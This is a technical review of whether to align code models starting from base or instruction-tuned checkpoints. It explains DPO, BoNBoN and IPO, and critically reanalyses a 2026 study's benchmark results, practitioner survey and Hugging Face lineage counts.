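# Choosing a base or an instruction-tuned model as the starting point for alignment

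## The two starting points and the training that follows

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine those predictions, so that anyone can download a model and train it further. Many publish both a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model, which is the same network after extra training on how to answer questions and carry out requests. A team that wants a model to follow the team's preferences, for example in how it writes code, has to choose which of the two to start from.

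Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, compared aligning five base models with aligning their instruction-tuned counterparts. They call the first route "pretrained-to-aligned" and the second "finetuned-to-aligned".

### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all of the data. *OLMoTrace* (2025), a paper on a tool that matches a model's output against its training text, lists the token counts for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used 4,575 billion tokens, a later "midtraining" stage used 34 billion, and post-training, which covers everything after that, used 1.6 billion, or roughly one token in 2,900 of the total.

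A model fresh from pretraining can be a poor assistant. *Post-training*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's (2025) textbook on language processing, reproduces two replies from early work with GPT. The model responded to "Translate to French: The small dog" with a sentence about the small dog crossing the road. It responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Both replies make some sense as continuations, since a web page that contains one such exercise may well contain a list of them. An instruction-tuned model would probably reply "le petit chien" to the first prompt and give a few simple sentences about astronauts for the second.

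Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces most of that change. The developer collects prompts with good responses and continues training the model on them, still to predict the next token. Even a small amount of data can matter. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment in which adding 500 safety examples to a large instruction dataset made a model's answers substantially less harmful.

SFT shows the model good responses but no bad ones to compare them with. Preference tuning adds this comparison by using preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt with the better one marked. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, someone asks whether garlic helps with colds. The preferred response is that it can help but may make you stink, and the rejected one is that garlic is possibly one of the best natural antibiotics, so it would help. The marks may come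 from annotators, votes on sites such as Reddit, or another language model.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) includes replies from before and after preference tuning. When asked for a list of dirty words, a small model answered "how about this?" after SFT alone. After preference tuning, it answered "I'm afraid that's not something I support."

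Some developers add a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems and earns a reward when an automatic check finds the answer correct. The OLMo Team's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the OLMo 2 Instruct models went through SFT, then a preference method called direct preference optimization (DPO), then this reinforcement learning stage. The Instruct models in *Olmo 3* (2025) followed the same order.

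### The two routes

Sivapiran and Uddin start the pretrained-to-aligned route from the base model and the finetuned-to-aligned route from the instruction-tuned one, then apply the same training sequence to both. They first run SFT on the preferred response in each pair, for about 120,000 steps or two passes through the data, and then start preference tuning from the resulting model. The pretrained-to-aligned route therefore still includes SFT, but Sivapiran and Uddin run it instead of the model's developer.

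"Alignment" in these names has the narrow sense of tuning a model on preferences, which can be about anything. In one of Sivapiran and Uddin's examples, the request is for a function that handles passwords. The preferred code stores a salted hash, and the rejected code appends the password to a plain text file. Another example shows two versions of a function that finds the longest common prefix of a list of words, one with descriptive variable names and the other with single letters. The pairs for correctness need no human opinion. Sivapiran and Uddin ran the model's own programs against tests, then used a random program that passed as the preferred response and one that failed as the rejected response.

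Making an AI system safe is a much wider task that includes how people could misuse the system and how it behaves in situations its training data never covered. For example, a model can improve on every pair about variable names without becoming safer.

Most instruction-tuned checkpoints (saved sets of weights) have had preference tuning as well as supervised training on instructions and responses. Sivapiran and Uddin's description of these models mentions only the supervised training, but the OLMo recipes include both stages. A team on the finetuned-to-aligned route is therefore usually aligning a model for the second time, on top of preferences that somebody else chose. If the developer's annotators liked long explanations and the team wants terse code, the second round has to counteract the preference learned in the first.

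### What a base model may already contain

Jurafsky and Martin define a base model as one that has been pretrained but has had neither instruction tuning nor preference alignment. The definition depends on which stages the developer has run, not on what text those stages contained. This distinction mattered little until developers began dividing pretraining itself into phases.

The OLMo Team saved a specialised data mix, Dolmino Mix 1124, for the last phase of pretraining and reported that it significantly improved results on many benchmarks. The base models of *Olmo 3* went through pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts. A checkpoint labelled "base" therefore already reflects whatever data the developer used in midtraining.

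Specialised midtraining data isn't necessarily instruction data, and the stage's name doesn't show whether it is. But *OLMoTrace* reports 34 billion tokens for midtraining and 1.6 billion for all of post-training, so even a small share of instruction data could blur the line between base and instruction-tuned models. If just 5 percent of the midtraining text had the form of questions with answers, or requests with responses, the base model would have seen more text of that form than SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning together supplied later. Aligning such a model would be more like a second round of tuning than a first.

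Anyone can inspect the training mix of the OLMo models because the developer releases the full data. The OLMo Team contrasts this with "open-weight only" models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Two of the five base models in Sivapiran and Uddin's comparison belong to the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which leaves some doubt about how much instruction text those two had already been trained on. "Base" can safely be taken to mean only that the developer ran no separate instruction or preference tuning. A team can also test a model with a few plain requests. If a base model translates "the small dog" without any examples in the prompt, it was probably trained on a good deal of text containing similar requests.

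### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out to simplify the older method of learning from preferences. That method trains a separate reward model on the pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

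The problem has an exact solution. For a prompt x and a response y with reward r(x, y), the best model is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice. Rafailov and colleagues got rid of it by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

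They then assumed, as most work in this area does, that the probability of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) is the same for both and drops out of the subtraction. What remains is the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E [ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

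Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained, with weights θ, assigns to the whole response. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, whose weights stay fixed. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability, and E is the average over all pairs. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Jurafsky and Martin give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β.

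For the garlic pair, using invented numbers, the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −24 and the rejected one −22, so it would produce the rejected response about seven times as often. With β = 0.1, the loss changes as follows.

| State of the model | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | Margin gained over the reference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
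| Start of training | −24 | −22 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Later, preferred response more likely | −21 | −27 | 8 | 0.371 |
| Later, both responses less likely | −26 | −32 | 8 | 0.371 |

In the middle row, the preferred response has gained 3 and the rejected one has lost 5. The difference is 8, which β scales down to 0.8; σ(0.8) is 0.69, and the negative logarithm of that is 0.371. The last row has the same loss, even though the preferred response has become less likely than it was at the start, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two changes.

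DPO training normally starts with the model and the reference identical, as in the first row. Both ratios then equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, and the loss is 0.693, whatever probabilities the model gives the two responses. This is true even of an instruction-tuned model that already gives the preferred response a log-probability of −15 and the rejected one −30. The gradient weights each pair according to how far the model has moved from its reference, and at the first step that weight is one half for every pair. DPO therefore begins by giving pairs the model already ranks correctly the same weight as pairs it ranks incorrectly.

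The starting point supplies both the initial weights and the reference model for this procedure. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference if one exists. Otherwise, they train one on the preferred responses so that the reference better matches the model that produced the data. Sivapiran and Uddin's SFT stage has the same form, so in the standard setup the reference is the downloaded checkpoint plus the team's own SFT, whether that checkpoint is a base or an instruction-tuned model. If that SFT has already weakened something in an instruction-tuned model, the penalty in DPO does not restore it, because the penalty keeps the model close to its weakened state.

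The exact solution above shows how much the reference can matter. Suppose the reward of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one by 0.5, with β = 0.1. The ideal model then multiplies the reference's odds for the preferred response by e^5, or about 148. If the reference descends from an instruction-tuned model and assigns the two responses equal probability, the final odds are about 148 to 1 for the preferred response. If it descends from a base model and assigns the rejected response a thousand times the probability of the preferred one, the final odds are still about 7 to 1 for the rejected response.

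Real training follows this ideal only loosely. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where one response wins every recorded comparison. Under DPO's assumption, only an infinite difference in reward fits such data, and the ideal model then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. This is common with small samples, because a response that people prefer only 80 percent of the time can easily win all of a handful of comparisons. The formula then keeps the model less close to the reference than it suggests, and early stopping has to help keep it there.

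### BoNBoN, and which IPO it uses

Sivapiran and Uddin's other method, BoNBoN, trains a model to imitate best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from a reference model, ranks them, and returns the best. Gui and colleagues show that the returned response beats a fresh one from the reference model with probability n / (n + 1), which is 89 percent for n = 8. The KL divergence from the reference is log n − (n − 1) / n, or about 1.2 for n = 8. No policy at the same divergence can improve on the win rate by as much as one percentage point. Best-of-n sampling requires no training, but it has to generate n responses for every one the user sees, which BoNBoN avoids.

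The loss has two parts:

L_BoNBoN = α · L_SFT + (1 − α) · L_IPO

L_SFT = −E [ log π_θ(y_best | x) ]

L_IPO = E [ ( log( π_θ(y_best | x) / π_θ(y_worst | x) ) − log( π_0(y_best | x) / π_0(y_worst | x) ) − m )² ]

The SFT part raises the probability of the best of the n responses. The IPO part compares the best with the worst and measures the gap relative to the reference model, π_0. Unlike DPO, it has a finite target, m, and penalizes overshooting as much as falling short. The target depends only on n and equals (n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), which is 1 for n = 2 and about 18.15 for n = 8. The weight α has to be chosen by hand. Gui and colleagues set it to 0.005 and report that the two parts then contribute about equally.

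Each part makes up for a weakness of the other. In the paper's experiments, SFT on the best responses barely improved on the reference model. The IPO part learns much more from the same data, but it controls only the gap, so both probabilities may fall (see the last row of the table above). In the paper's runs, the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. The SFT part counters this by keeping the best response likely.

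They tested the combination on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, in dialogue and summarization. DPO and IPO matched its win rate only in runs that changed the model much more, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length. An existing reward model judged the responses instead of a person, and the tested model was small even for 2024, so the results are good evidence about the mechanism but weaker evidence about current models.

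There is some confusion about the name IPO. Gui and colleagues take it from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who use it to mean identity preference optimization. The general objective in Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' paper applies a function Ψ to the probability q that one response beats another. DPO corresponds to Ψ(q) = log( q / (1 − q) ), which has no upper limit. Raising q from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to Ψ, more than the 0.41 added by raising it from 0.50 to 0.60. IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, so the incentive to push q towards 1 stays bounded.

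Sivapiran and Uddin expand the abbreviation as "Iterative Preference Optimization" and cite a different paper, on reasoning. This is wrong for BoNBoN, which does not depend on repeated rounds. They correctly describe the training as SFT on the best responses plus a contrast between best and worst, as Gui and colleagues do, so probably only the name and citation are wrong.

A difference in the data may matter more. Gui and colleagues derive m for the best and worst of n ranked responses, but a program chosen at random from those that pass their tests is not the best of n in any ranking. The guarantee of imitating best-of-n sampling therefore does not automatically apply to pairs that include such a program.

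### Relative improvement and absolute performance

The two routes start from different scores, and a comparison of their results depends heavily on the measure. Sivapiran and Uddin mainly report relative improvement:

relative improvement = (score after training − score before training) / score before training × 100%

Absolute performance is the score after training. Suppose one model answers 20 of 100 test questions correctly before training and 30 afterwards, while another goes from 60 to 63. The first model's relative improvement is 50 percent and the second's is 5 percent, but the second still answers more than twice as many questions correctly. If its score had dropped to 57, its relative improvement would have been −5 percent.

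A low starting score inflates the percentage improvement, and a high one limits it. A model that goes from one correct answer to two has improved by 100 percent. A model that starts at 60 out of 100 can improve by at most 67 percent, while one that starts at 20 can improve by up to 400 percent. Each route uses its own checkpoint as the baseline, so percentages from different routes have different denominators, and the model with the larger percentage may well be the worse one.

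## What practitioners say they weigh

Benchmarks can show the results of starting from each kind of model but not how teams choose between them, so Sivapiran and Uddin also surveyed 30 machine-learning practitioners and software engineers. *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Sivapiran's 2026 master's thesis, includes the same study and survey results.

### Who answered

Sivapiran and Uddin used snowball sampling, starting with personal contacts at companies that work in this area, such as H2O, who then invited others they knew. The respondents came from a range of organisations and several universities. All respondents read an online tutorial on aligning language models for code before answering. The survey was open from 5 to 31 January 2026.

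Sixteen of the 30 respondents had three to five years of relevant experience, but only 14 of the 30 had fine-tuned and aligned a language model themselves. The other 16 answered "familiar but not done" or "no experience", so their answers about what drives the choice describe what they would expect to weigh or have seen colleagues weigh.

### The answers

The published results are percentages. With 30 respondents, they correspond to the following head counts.

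| Question | Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| How important is the choice of route? | Very important | 12 | 40.0% |
| | Somewhat important | 14 | 46.7% |
| What is your typical starting point? | Evaluate both | 10 | 33.3% |
| Which factors influence the choice? (any number) | Task requirements | 24 | 80.0% |
| | Compute resources | 22 | 73.3% |
| | Time constraints | 16 | 53.3% |
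| | Expected improvement | 14 | 46.7% |
| Which measure do you put first? | Relative improvement | 15 | 50.0% |
| | Absolute performance | 12 | 40.0% |
| Which outcome would you deploy? | Option A (described below) | 14 | 46.7% |

Of the 30 people, 26 called the choice very or somewhat important. Only 14 of the 30 had ever aligned a model, so at least 12 of those 26 had not.

The question about starting points had four possible answers: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, both, or not applicable. Sivapiran and Uddin report only that 10 people evaluate both. They take this as confirmation that teams face a real decision instead of following a fixed practice, which is fair for those 10. But the split among the other 20 would probably be more useful to a team making the choice. If 18 of them usually started from an instruction-tuned model, the field would have a strong default with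 some people checking the alternative, whereas an even split would mean there was no default.

The results for the question about factors have a similar gap. The question had six options, but neither the paper nor the thesis gives the shares for two of them, degradation risk and prior experience. Sivapiran and Uddin call the four factors they do report "key considerations", which suggests that the other two got fewer votes, but they don't say so. The missing shares should be easy to count from the anonymized responses in the replication package. The omission of degradation risk is odd, because in the same paper's experiment Sivapiran and Uddin treat degradation as one of the main hazards of the finetuned-to-aligned route.

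A tick next to any of the four reported factors doesn't show whether that factor led the respondent to choose a base or an instruction-tuned model. For example, of two respondents who tick compute, one may start from an instruction-tuned model because someone else has already paid for the SFT, while the other may start from a base model because their team has the budget to do its own.

Respondents also had to choose from a fixed list of options. The list did not include the amount of preference data a team has, the model's licence, whether the developer has released a base checkpoint, or a wish to keep the tuned model's refusals and other safety behaviour. Some of these might fall under "task requirements", which is broad enough to cover almost anything and may have received some of its 24 votes for that reason.

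### Relative gains and the deployment scenario

Fifteen respondents put relative improvement first and 12 put absolute performance first. Respondents could also choose "both" and note which measure took priority, but the published figures don't show whether the 15 and the 12 include people who did. The numbers support Sivapiran and Uddin's conclusion that both measures matter in practice, but they don't show that relative improvement is more popular. If 27 people chose by tossing a coin, the split would be at least this uneven about 70 percent of the time.

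People who develop training methods have good reason to care about relative improvement, because it measures what the method contributed. There is much less reason to care about it when shipping a model, because users only interact with the finished model. The survey asked for each person's primary role, but neither publication includes a breakdown of this answer by role, which would help to explain it.

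The last question made the trade-off concrete. Respondents had to choose between two outcomes for a production deployment:

- Option A: a 40 percent relative improvement in non-functional properties (security, compliance, readability), reaching 80 percent overall.
- Option B: a 5 percent relative improvement, reaching 85 percent overall, with standard code quality.

Option A stands for the pretrained-to-aligned route and option B for the finetuned-to-aligned route. The question doesn't give the starting scores, but the formula for relative improvement does:

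starting score = final score / (1 + relative improvement)

Option A: 80 / 1.40 ≈ 57.1

Option B: 85 / 1.05 ≈ 81.0

The first model gains about 23 points and the second about 4, but the second model scored higher before alignment than the first did after it. If the two scores measure the same thing, option B is the better choice for a team that only cares about the deployed model.

But the options differ in more than their numbers. Option A comes with security, compliance and readability, while option B comes with "standard code quality". A bank's software engineer could reasonably pick A because a security failure would harm the bank more than a few extra bugs, and might not care about relative improvement at all. Another engineer could assume that "80 percent overall" already takes security into account, and pick B. We can't tell from the answers how each engineer read the options.

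Only 14 of the 30 participants chose option A. If everyone answered the question, the other 16 chose option B, so a slight majority preferred the higher final score even though option A had the more attractive description. Sivapiran and Uddin nevertheless interpret the result as evidence that practitioners value large relative improvements in security and compliance even when absolute performance is lower, and they say it validates their decision to report both measures.

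In the scenario, the base-model route also has benefits that the experiment didn't measure. Sivapiran and Uddin tested non-functional quality with CODAL, a benchmark in which a language model rates code for instruction following, explanation, efficiency, readability and style. That list includes only one of the three properties named in option A, readability, and Sivapiran notes elsewhere in the thesis that CODAL does not address security. The five-point gap between the two final scores is also smaller than the gap between the routes on most of the experiment's benchmarks.

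A fairer question would describe two models' scores on the same security test, one rising from 57 to 80 and the other from 81 to 85. Anyone who still chose the first model would actually prefer relative gains, or perhaps believe that a model that has improved quickly will keep improving with more training. That belief isn't unreasonable, but it is a prediction about the next training run, and the original question was about deployment.

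### How much 30 answers can support

If the 30 respondents were a random sample of practitioners, the 95 percent interval for 26 of 30 would run from about 70 to 95 percent (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). That would be good evidence that most practitioners consider the choice at least somewhat important, though the size of the majority would remain uncertain. For the 14 who chose option A, the interval would run from about 30 to 64 percent, so either option could be the favourite.

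The ranking of the factors is a bit more robust at its ends than in the middle. Everyone answered the same question, so at least 10 people must have ticked task requirements without ticking expected improvement. That difference is unlikely to be due to who happened to answer. But task requirements is only two votes ahead of compute, so the two would have tied if two people had left task requirements unticked.

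These calculations account only for random sampling error, but the respondents were not a random sample. The first respondents were people the researchers knew at companies that focus on this area, and they passed the invitation to their contacts. People who work on alignment are more likely than other engineers to find a question about alignment important, and those who find it important are more likely to spend time on a tutorial and survey about it. Both effects probably raised the count of 26 out of 30. Recruiting more respondents in the same way would narrow the interval but not remove this bias.

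Snowball sampling can also make the interval too narrow. Colleagues often share tools, habits and opinions, so five answers from one company may contain little more information than two or three independent ones. If the 30 answers contained only as much information as 15 independent ones, the interval for the same 87 percent would run from about 62 to 96 percent. Calculating the right correction requires knowing who invited whom, which the publications don't report.

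The tutorial is harder to judge. More than half the respondents had never aligned a model, so Sivapiran and Uddin had to make sure everyone understood the questions. But the tutorial came from researchers who had just completed a study of this choice, and reading about a subject can easily make it seem more important. Every participant read it, so there is no comparison group. Asking about importance both before and after the tutorial would have been a simple check. The replication data could still be used for another, comparing the 14 people who had aligned models with the 16 who hadn't. The answers of the 14 deserve more weight because they had experience as well as the tutorial to draw on.

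The survey is therefore most useful for claims that need only a few examples, such as that some practitioners evaluate both routes and some consider compute and time when choosing. Ten or 20 people are enough to establish that, however the researchers found them. A claim such as "80 percent of practitioners weigh the task" would need a much better sample.

### Which checkpoints people fine-tune

Public model repositories make it possible to compare these answers with what developers do. Developers who fine-tune an open-weight model often upload the result to Hugging Face, the largest such repository, and many record which model they started from. If they mostly started from instruction-tuned models, that would suggest developers choose them by default, even if the survey's respondents say they evaluate both.

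In Hugging Face's metadata, the "base model" of a fine-tuned model is its parent, which may itself be instruction-tuned. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which uses the metadata of 1.86 million models on the site to trace their family trees, explains that a tag beginning with "base_model:finetune:" links a fine-tuned model to its parent. Counting these tags would therefore not show how many developers started alignment from a pretrained model, because the total would also include models tuned from an instruction-tuned one.

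Many descendants also involve no further training. Laufer and colleagues describe a family of 147 models descended from IBM's Granite 3.1. Only five of the root model's 18 direct children are fine-tunes. The other 13 are quantizations, copies whose weights take up less memory so they can run on cheaper hardware. Quantizations are evidence that people want to run the model, but counting them doesn't measure where people prefer to start training.

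Download counts are also weak evidence of which models people choose to fine-tune. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the ten most downloaded included compressed copies of two small instruction-tuned models, one from the Llama 3.2 family and one from Qwen2.5. People can use instruction-tuned models straight away, so these models would be popular even if few people fine-tuned them. The site's metadata often lacks details such as which model another was derived from, so Longpre and colleagues also hired annotators to record them.

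Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give some counts of fine-tunes by parent model in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, which tests a method for detecting a model's ancestors. They selected 455 popular models of up to 3 billion parameters from Hugging Face and kept only those with an explicit record of their descent. They then listed the 20 parents with the most derived models in this sample.

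In that list, 92 derived models have an instruct or chat model as their parent, 92 have a parent labelled "base", and 55 have a parent with some other label, such as "reasoning" or "code". The labels are not entirely reliable, though. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B are labelled as base models, but their maker had already tuned them; the untuned versions have "Base" in their names, and Qwen3-0.6B-Base has its own entry in the list. Counting those two as tuned and sorting the 55 by how each parent was trained gives about 133 models built on tuned parents and 106 built on base models. The 133 include 21 descendants of a DeepSeek model, the most common parent among the 55, which its maker had trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. It is not a typical instruction-tuned model, and without its descendants the totals would be 112 and 106.

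The totals don't show the large differences between families. The last model in the list has six derived models, so any counterpart missing from the list has at most six.

| Model | Derived from the tuned version | Derived from the base version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17 | 6 or fewer |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12 | 6 or fewer |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 11 | 7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 or fewer | 15 |
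| Gemma 2B | 6 or fewer | 14 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 6 or fewer | 11 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 6 or fewer | 10 |

The tuned version leads in the first four rows and the base version in the last four. Developers in this sample built more often on the base version of DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, one of the five models in Sivapiran and Uddin's experiment. The base counts may slightly overstate how often outside teams choose base models, because a developer's own instruction-tuned model can appear among the descendants of its base model.

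Starting from an already fine-tuned model also seems common in the sample as a whole. Of its 377 derived models, 118 had both a recorded parent and a recorded grandparent, which means the parent was itself fine-tuned, though not necessarily to follow instructions. The real share could well be higher, since the records include only ancestors that developers chose to declare.

All these figures describe a benchmark sample of small, popular models and can't be generalized to Hugging Face as a whole. They also cover every kind of fine-tuning, including work unrelated to preferences, and exclude models that companies train and keep private. Within those limits, they are consistent with the survey's finding that both starting points are in regular use. They can't confirm that a third of practitioners evaluate both, because a team that tries two checkpoints may upload only the one that worked better.

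## How much each starting point gains on code tasks

Sivapiran and Uddin tested which starting point gives the better result by giving five base models and their instruction-tuned counterparts the same training. Upload counts show only which models developers start from, not how good the results are.

### The experiment

One of the five models, Meta's Llama-3-8B, is general-purpose. The other four specialise in code: Meta's CodeLlama-7B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters. All five date from 2023 or 2024, so they were already old when the study came out in July 2026. Sivapiran and Uddin acknowledge that models above 70 billion parameters might respond differently.

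Sivapiran and Uddin generated the preference pairs with the models themselves, using an adapted version of the SelfCodeAlign pipeline. The pipeline starts with functions from a public collection of source code. A model names the coding concepts in a function, writes an instruction based on them, and writes several responses, which the pipeline runs to see whether they pass. For the quality data, they repeated the process with separate prompts for each of CODAL's five dimensions. They made one correctness dataset and one quality dataset for each model family, with between 31,000 and 73,000 pairs per dataset.

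The paper doesn't make clear which version of each model generated the pairs. It lists datasets for five families rather than for each of the ten models, and describes the generator as a "base model". If the base version generated the pairs for both routes, the instruction-tuned models spent their SFT stage imitating a weaker model, which could easily have lowered their scores. Only the base models would have had the advantage of training on text that resembles their own output. Models learn more efficiently from such text, which is why Sivapiran and Uddin generated separate data for each family.

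The SFT and preference stages each ran for about 120,000 steps on both routes. Using the same number of steps makes the routes easy to compare, but it doesn't tune the training to each one. An instruction-tuned model can already answer requests, so it might do better with a shorter or gentler SFT stage.

Sivapiran and Uddin used four benchmarks for correctness and efficiency:

- HumanEval has 164 problems. Each gives the opening of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, extended it to HumanEval+, which raises the average number of tests per problem from about 10 to 764. One program that passed the original tests returned the right list elements but didn't keep them in sorted order.
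- MBPP has 378 short Python problems in the version used here. MBPP+ has the same problems with 35 times as many tests.
- EvalPerf measures how efficient the generated code is, on 118 problems.
- EvoEval has 828 problems in seven categories, made by modifying existing problems so that models are less likely to have seen them in training.

These benchmarks, except EvalPerf, report pass@1, the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt. GPT-3.5 rated code quality out of ten for responses to CODAL's 500 problems.

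### Scores before and after training

The table gives pass@1 before any further training and after SFT plus DPO.

| Model | HumanEval, base | HumanEval, instruct | MBPP, base | MBPP, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.372 → 0.530 | 0.610 → 0.561 | 0.630 → 0.690 | 0.646 → 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.720 → 0.738 | 0.854 → 0.854 | 0.759 → 0.733 | 0.799 → 0.810 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.030 → 0.018 | 0.390 → 0.372 | 0.556 → 0.608 | 0.548 → 0.537 |
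| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.335 → 0.341 | 0.665 → 0.665 | 0.579 → 0.579 | 0.622 → 0.630 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 0.463 → 0.439 | 0.720 → 0.732 | 0.712 → 0.725 | 0.757 → 0.749 |

Llama-3-8B is the best example of a large gain from starting with the base model. The base model went from solving 61 HumanEval problems to 87, while the instruction-tuned model dropped from 100 to 92. This narrowed the gap from 39 problems to 5, mostly because the base model improved. A team that cared only about HumanEval would still do best to use the instruction-tuned model without further alignment.

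Sivapiran and Uddin conclude that base models gain more from alignment but still trail their instruction-tuned counterparts, whether or not those counterparts are also given the extra training. They attribute this to a trade-off between plasticity and stability. On HumanEval, the base models do trail in all five pairs with both training methods. The finding that base models gain more depends heavily on Llama, because no other base model gained more than five HumanEval problems with either method. DeepSeek-Coder-7B showed the opposite pattern after DPO, as the base model's score fell and the instruction-tuned model's rose.

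On MBPP, the aligned base models scored higher than the instruction-tuned models. The aligned Llama base model scored 0.690, compared with 0.646 for the untouched instruction-tuned model and 0.630 after DPO. CodeLlama's aligned base model scored 0.608, while its instruction-tuned version scored 0.548 before alignment and lower afterward. The aligned base models also led on MBPP+, which has stricter tests. The higher-scoring aligned base model in each family reached 0.574 for Llama and 0.481 for CodeLlama, compared with 0.542 and 0.458 for the instruction-tuned models.

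These leads are fairly small. On MBPP, they are 17 problems for Llama and 23 for CodeLlama, out of 378. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, warns that small score gaps need uncertainty estimates before they support a ranking. The study's tables give none. If the scores came from independent samples of problems, the 95 percent margin of error on each difference would be about seven points, more than either lead. But both models answered the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison would be more precise. For now, the MBPP results are good evidence that an aligned base model can at least match its instruction-tuned version.

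The starting scores help explain why this happened on MBPP and not on HumanEval. Before any alignment, CodeLlama's base model was slightly ahead on MBPP, and Llama's was only six problems behind. On HumanEval, every base model started at least 22 problems behind.

### Large percentages from small baselines

The study's most prominent quality result is a 75 percent improvement for the CodeLlama base model. The CODAL averages put that number in context.

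| Model | Base: before | Base: DPO | Base: BoNBoN | Instruct: before | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 5.42 | 6.53 | 6.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.27 | 1.42 | 1.47 | 7.59 | 7.58 | 7.48 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 3.35 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 6.19 | 6.20 | 6.22 |

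CodeLlama improved from 0.48 to 0.84 on a ten-point scale. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, gained the most points, rising from 5.42 to 6.53. That is about three times CodeLlama's gain in points, but only a 20 percent improvement over its own starting score.

Small baselines also exaggerate losses. In their introduction, Sivapiran and Uddin call CodeLlama's 40 percent drop in functional performance a "catastrophic failure". On HumanEval, its score fell from 0.030 to 0.018, or from five of 164 problems solved to three, so one more correct program would have halved the drop.

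A single very low baseline can dominate an average of percentage gains. Sivapiran and Uddin report that coding style in the base models improved by 108 percent on average. Their BoNBoN scores for the five models give almost exactly that average, but they include Llama's increase from 0.01 to 0.05, which counts as 400 percent. The average for the other four models is 36 percent.

The measure used also affects their claim that larger models respond better. On CODAL, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter base model gained 0.32 points and the 1.3-billion-parameter one gained 0.05, which is the 6.4-fold difference they report. In relative terms, their usual measure, the gains are nearly equal, at 27.8 and 26.3 percent.

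### Why some base scores are near zero

Four of the ten models start with CODAL scores below 1, which should be impossible under Sivapiran and Uddin's formula. The formula allows only ratings from 1 to 10, although they describe the scale in several places as running from 0 to 10.

The most likely explanation is that the judge couldn't rate some responses, perhaps because they were blank or contained no recognisable answer, and these counted as zero. The Llama base model's score of 0.01 for coding style would then mean that, of 100 responses, one got the lowest rating and 99 counted as zero. Its 400 percent improvement would be a rise from one total point to five across the 100 problems.

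The same reading would change the meaning of CodeLlama's 75 percent gain. Its ratings total about 242 points over the 500 problems before training and 422 after. If rated responses averaged 6 points, only about 40 were rated before training and 70 after. The gain could then come entirely from more responses being usable, with no change in code quality.

CodeLlama's makers published their own HumanEval scores, which can be used to check the model's baseline. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) reports 33.5 percent for the 7B base model and 34.8 percent for the instruction-tuned one.

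| HumanEval problems solved, of 164 | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Rozière and colleagues | 55 | 57 |
| Sivapiran and Uddin | 5 | 64 |

The two results for the instruction-tuned model are reasonably close, but the base model solved 50 fewer problems in the 2026 study. In the makers' evaluation, the two versions were almost level, so most of the gap that Sivapiran and Uddin found for this pair probably comes from how they tested the base model. Their own MBPP results support this, since the same base model solved more than half of those problems and should therefore be able to solve more than 3 percent of HumanEval.

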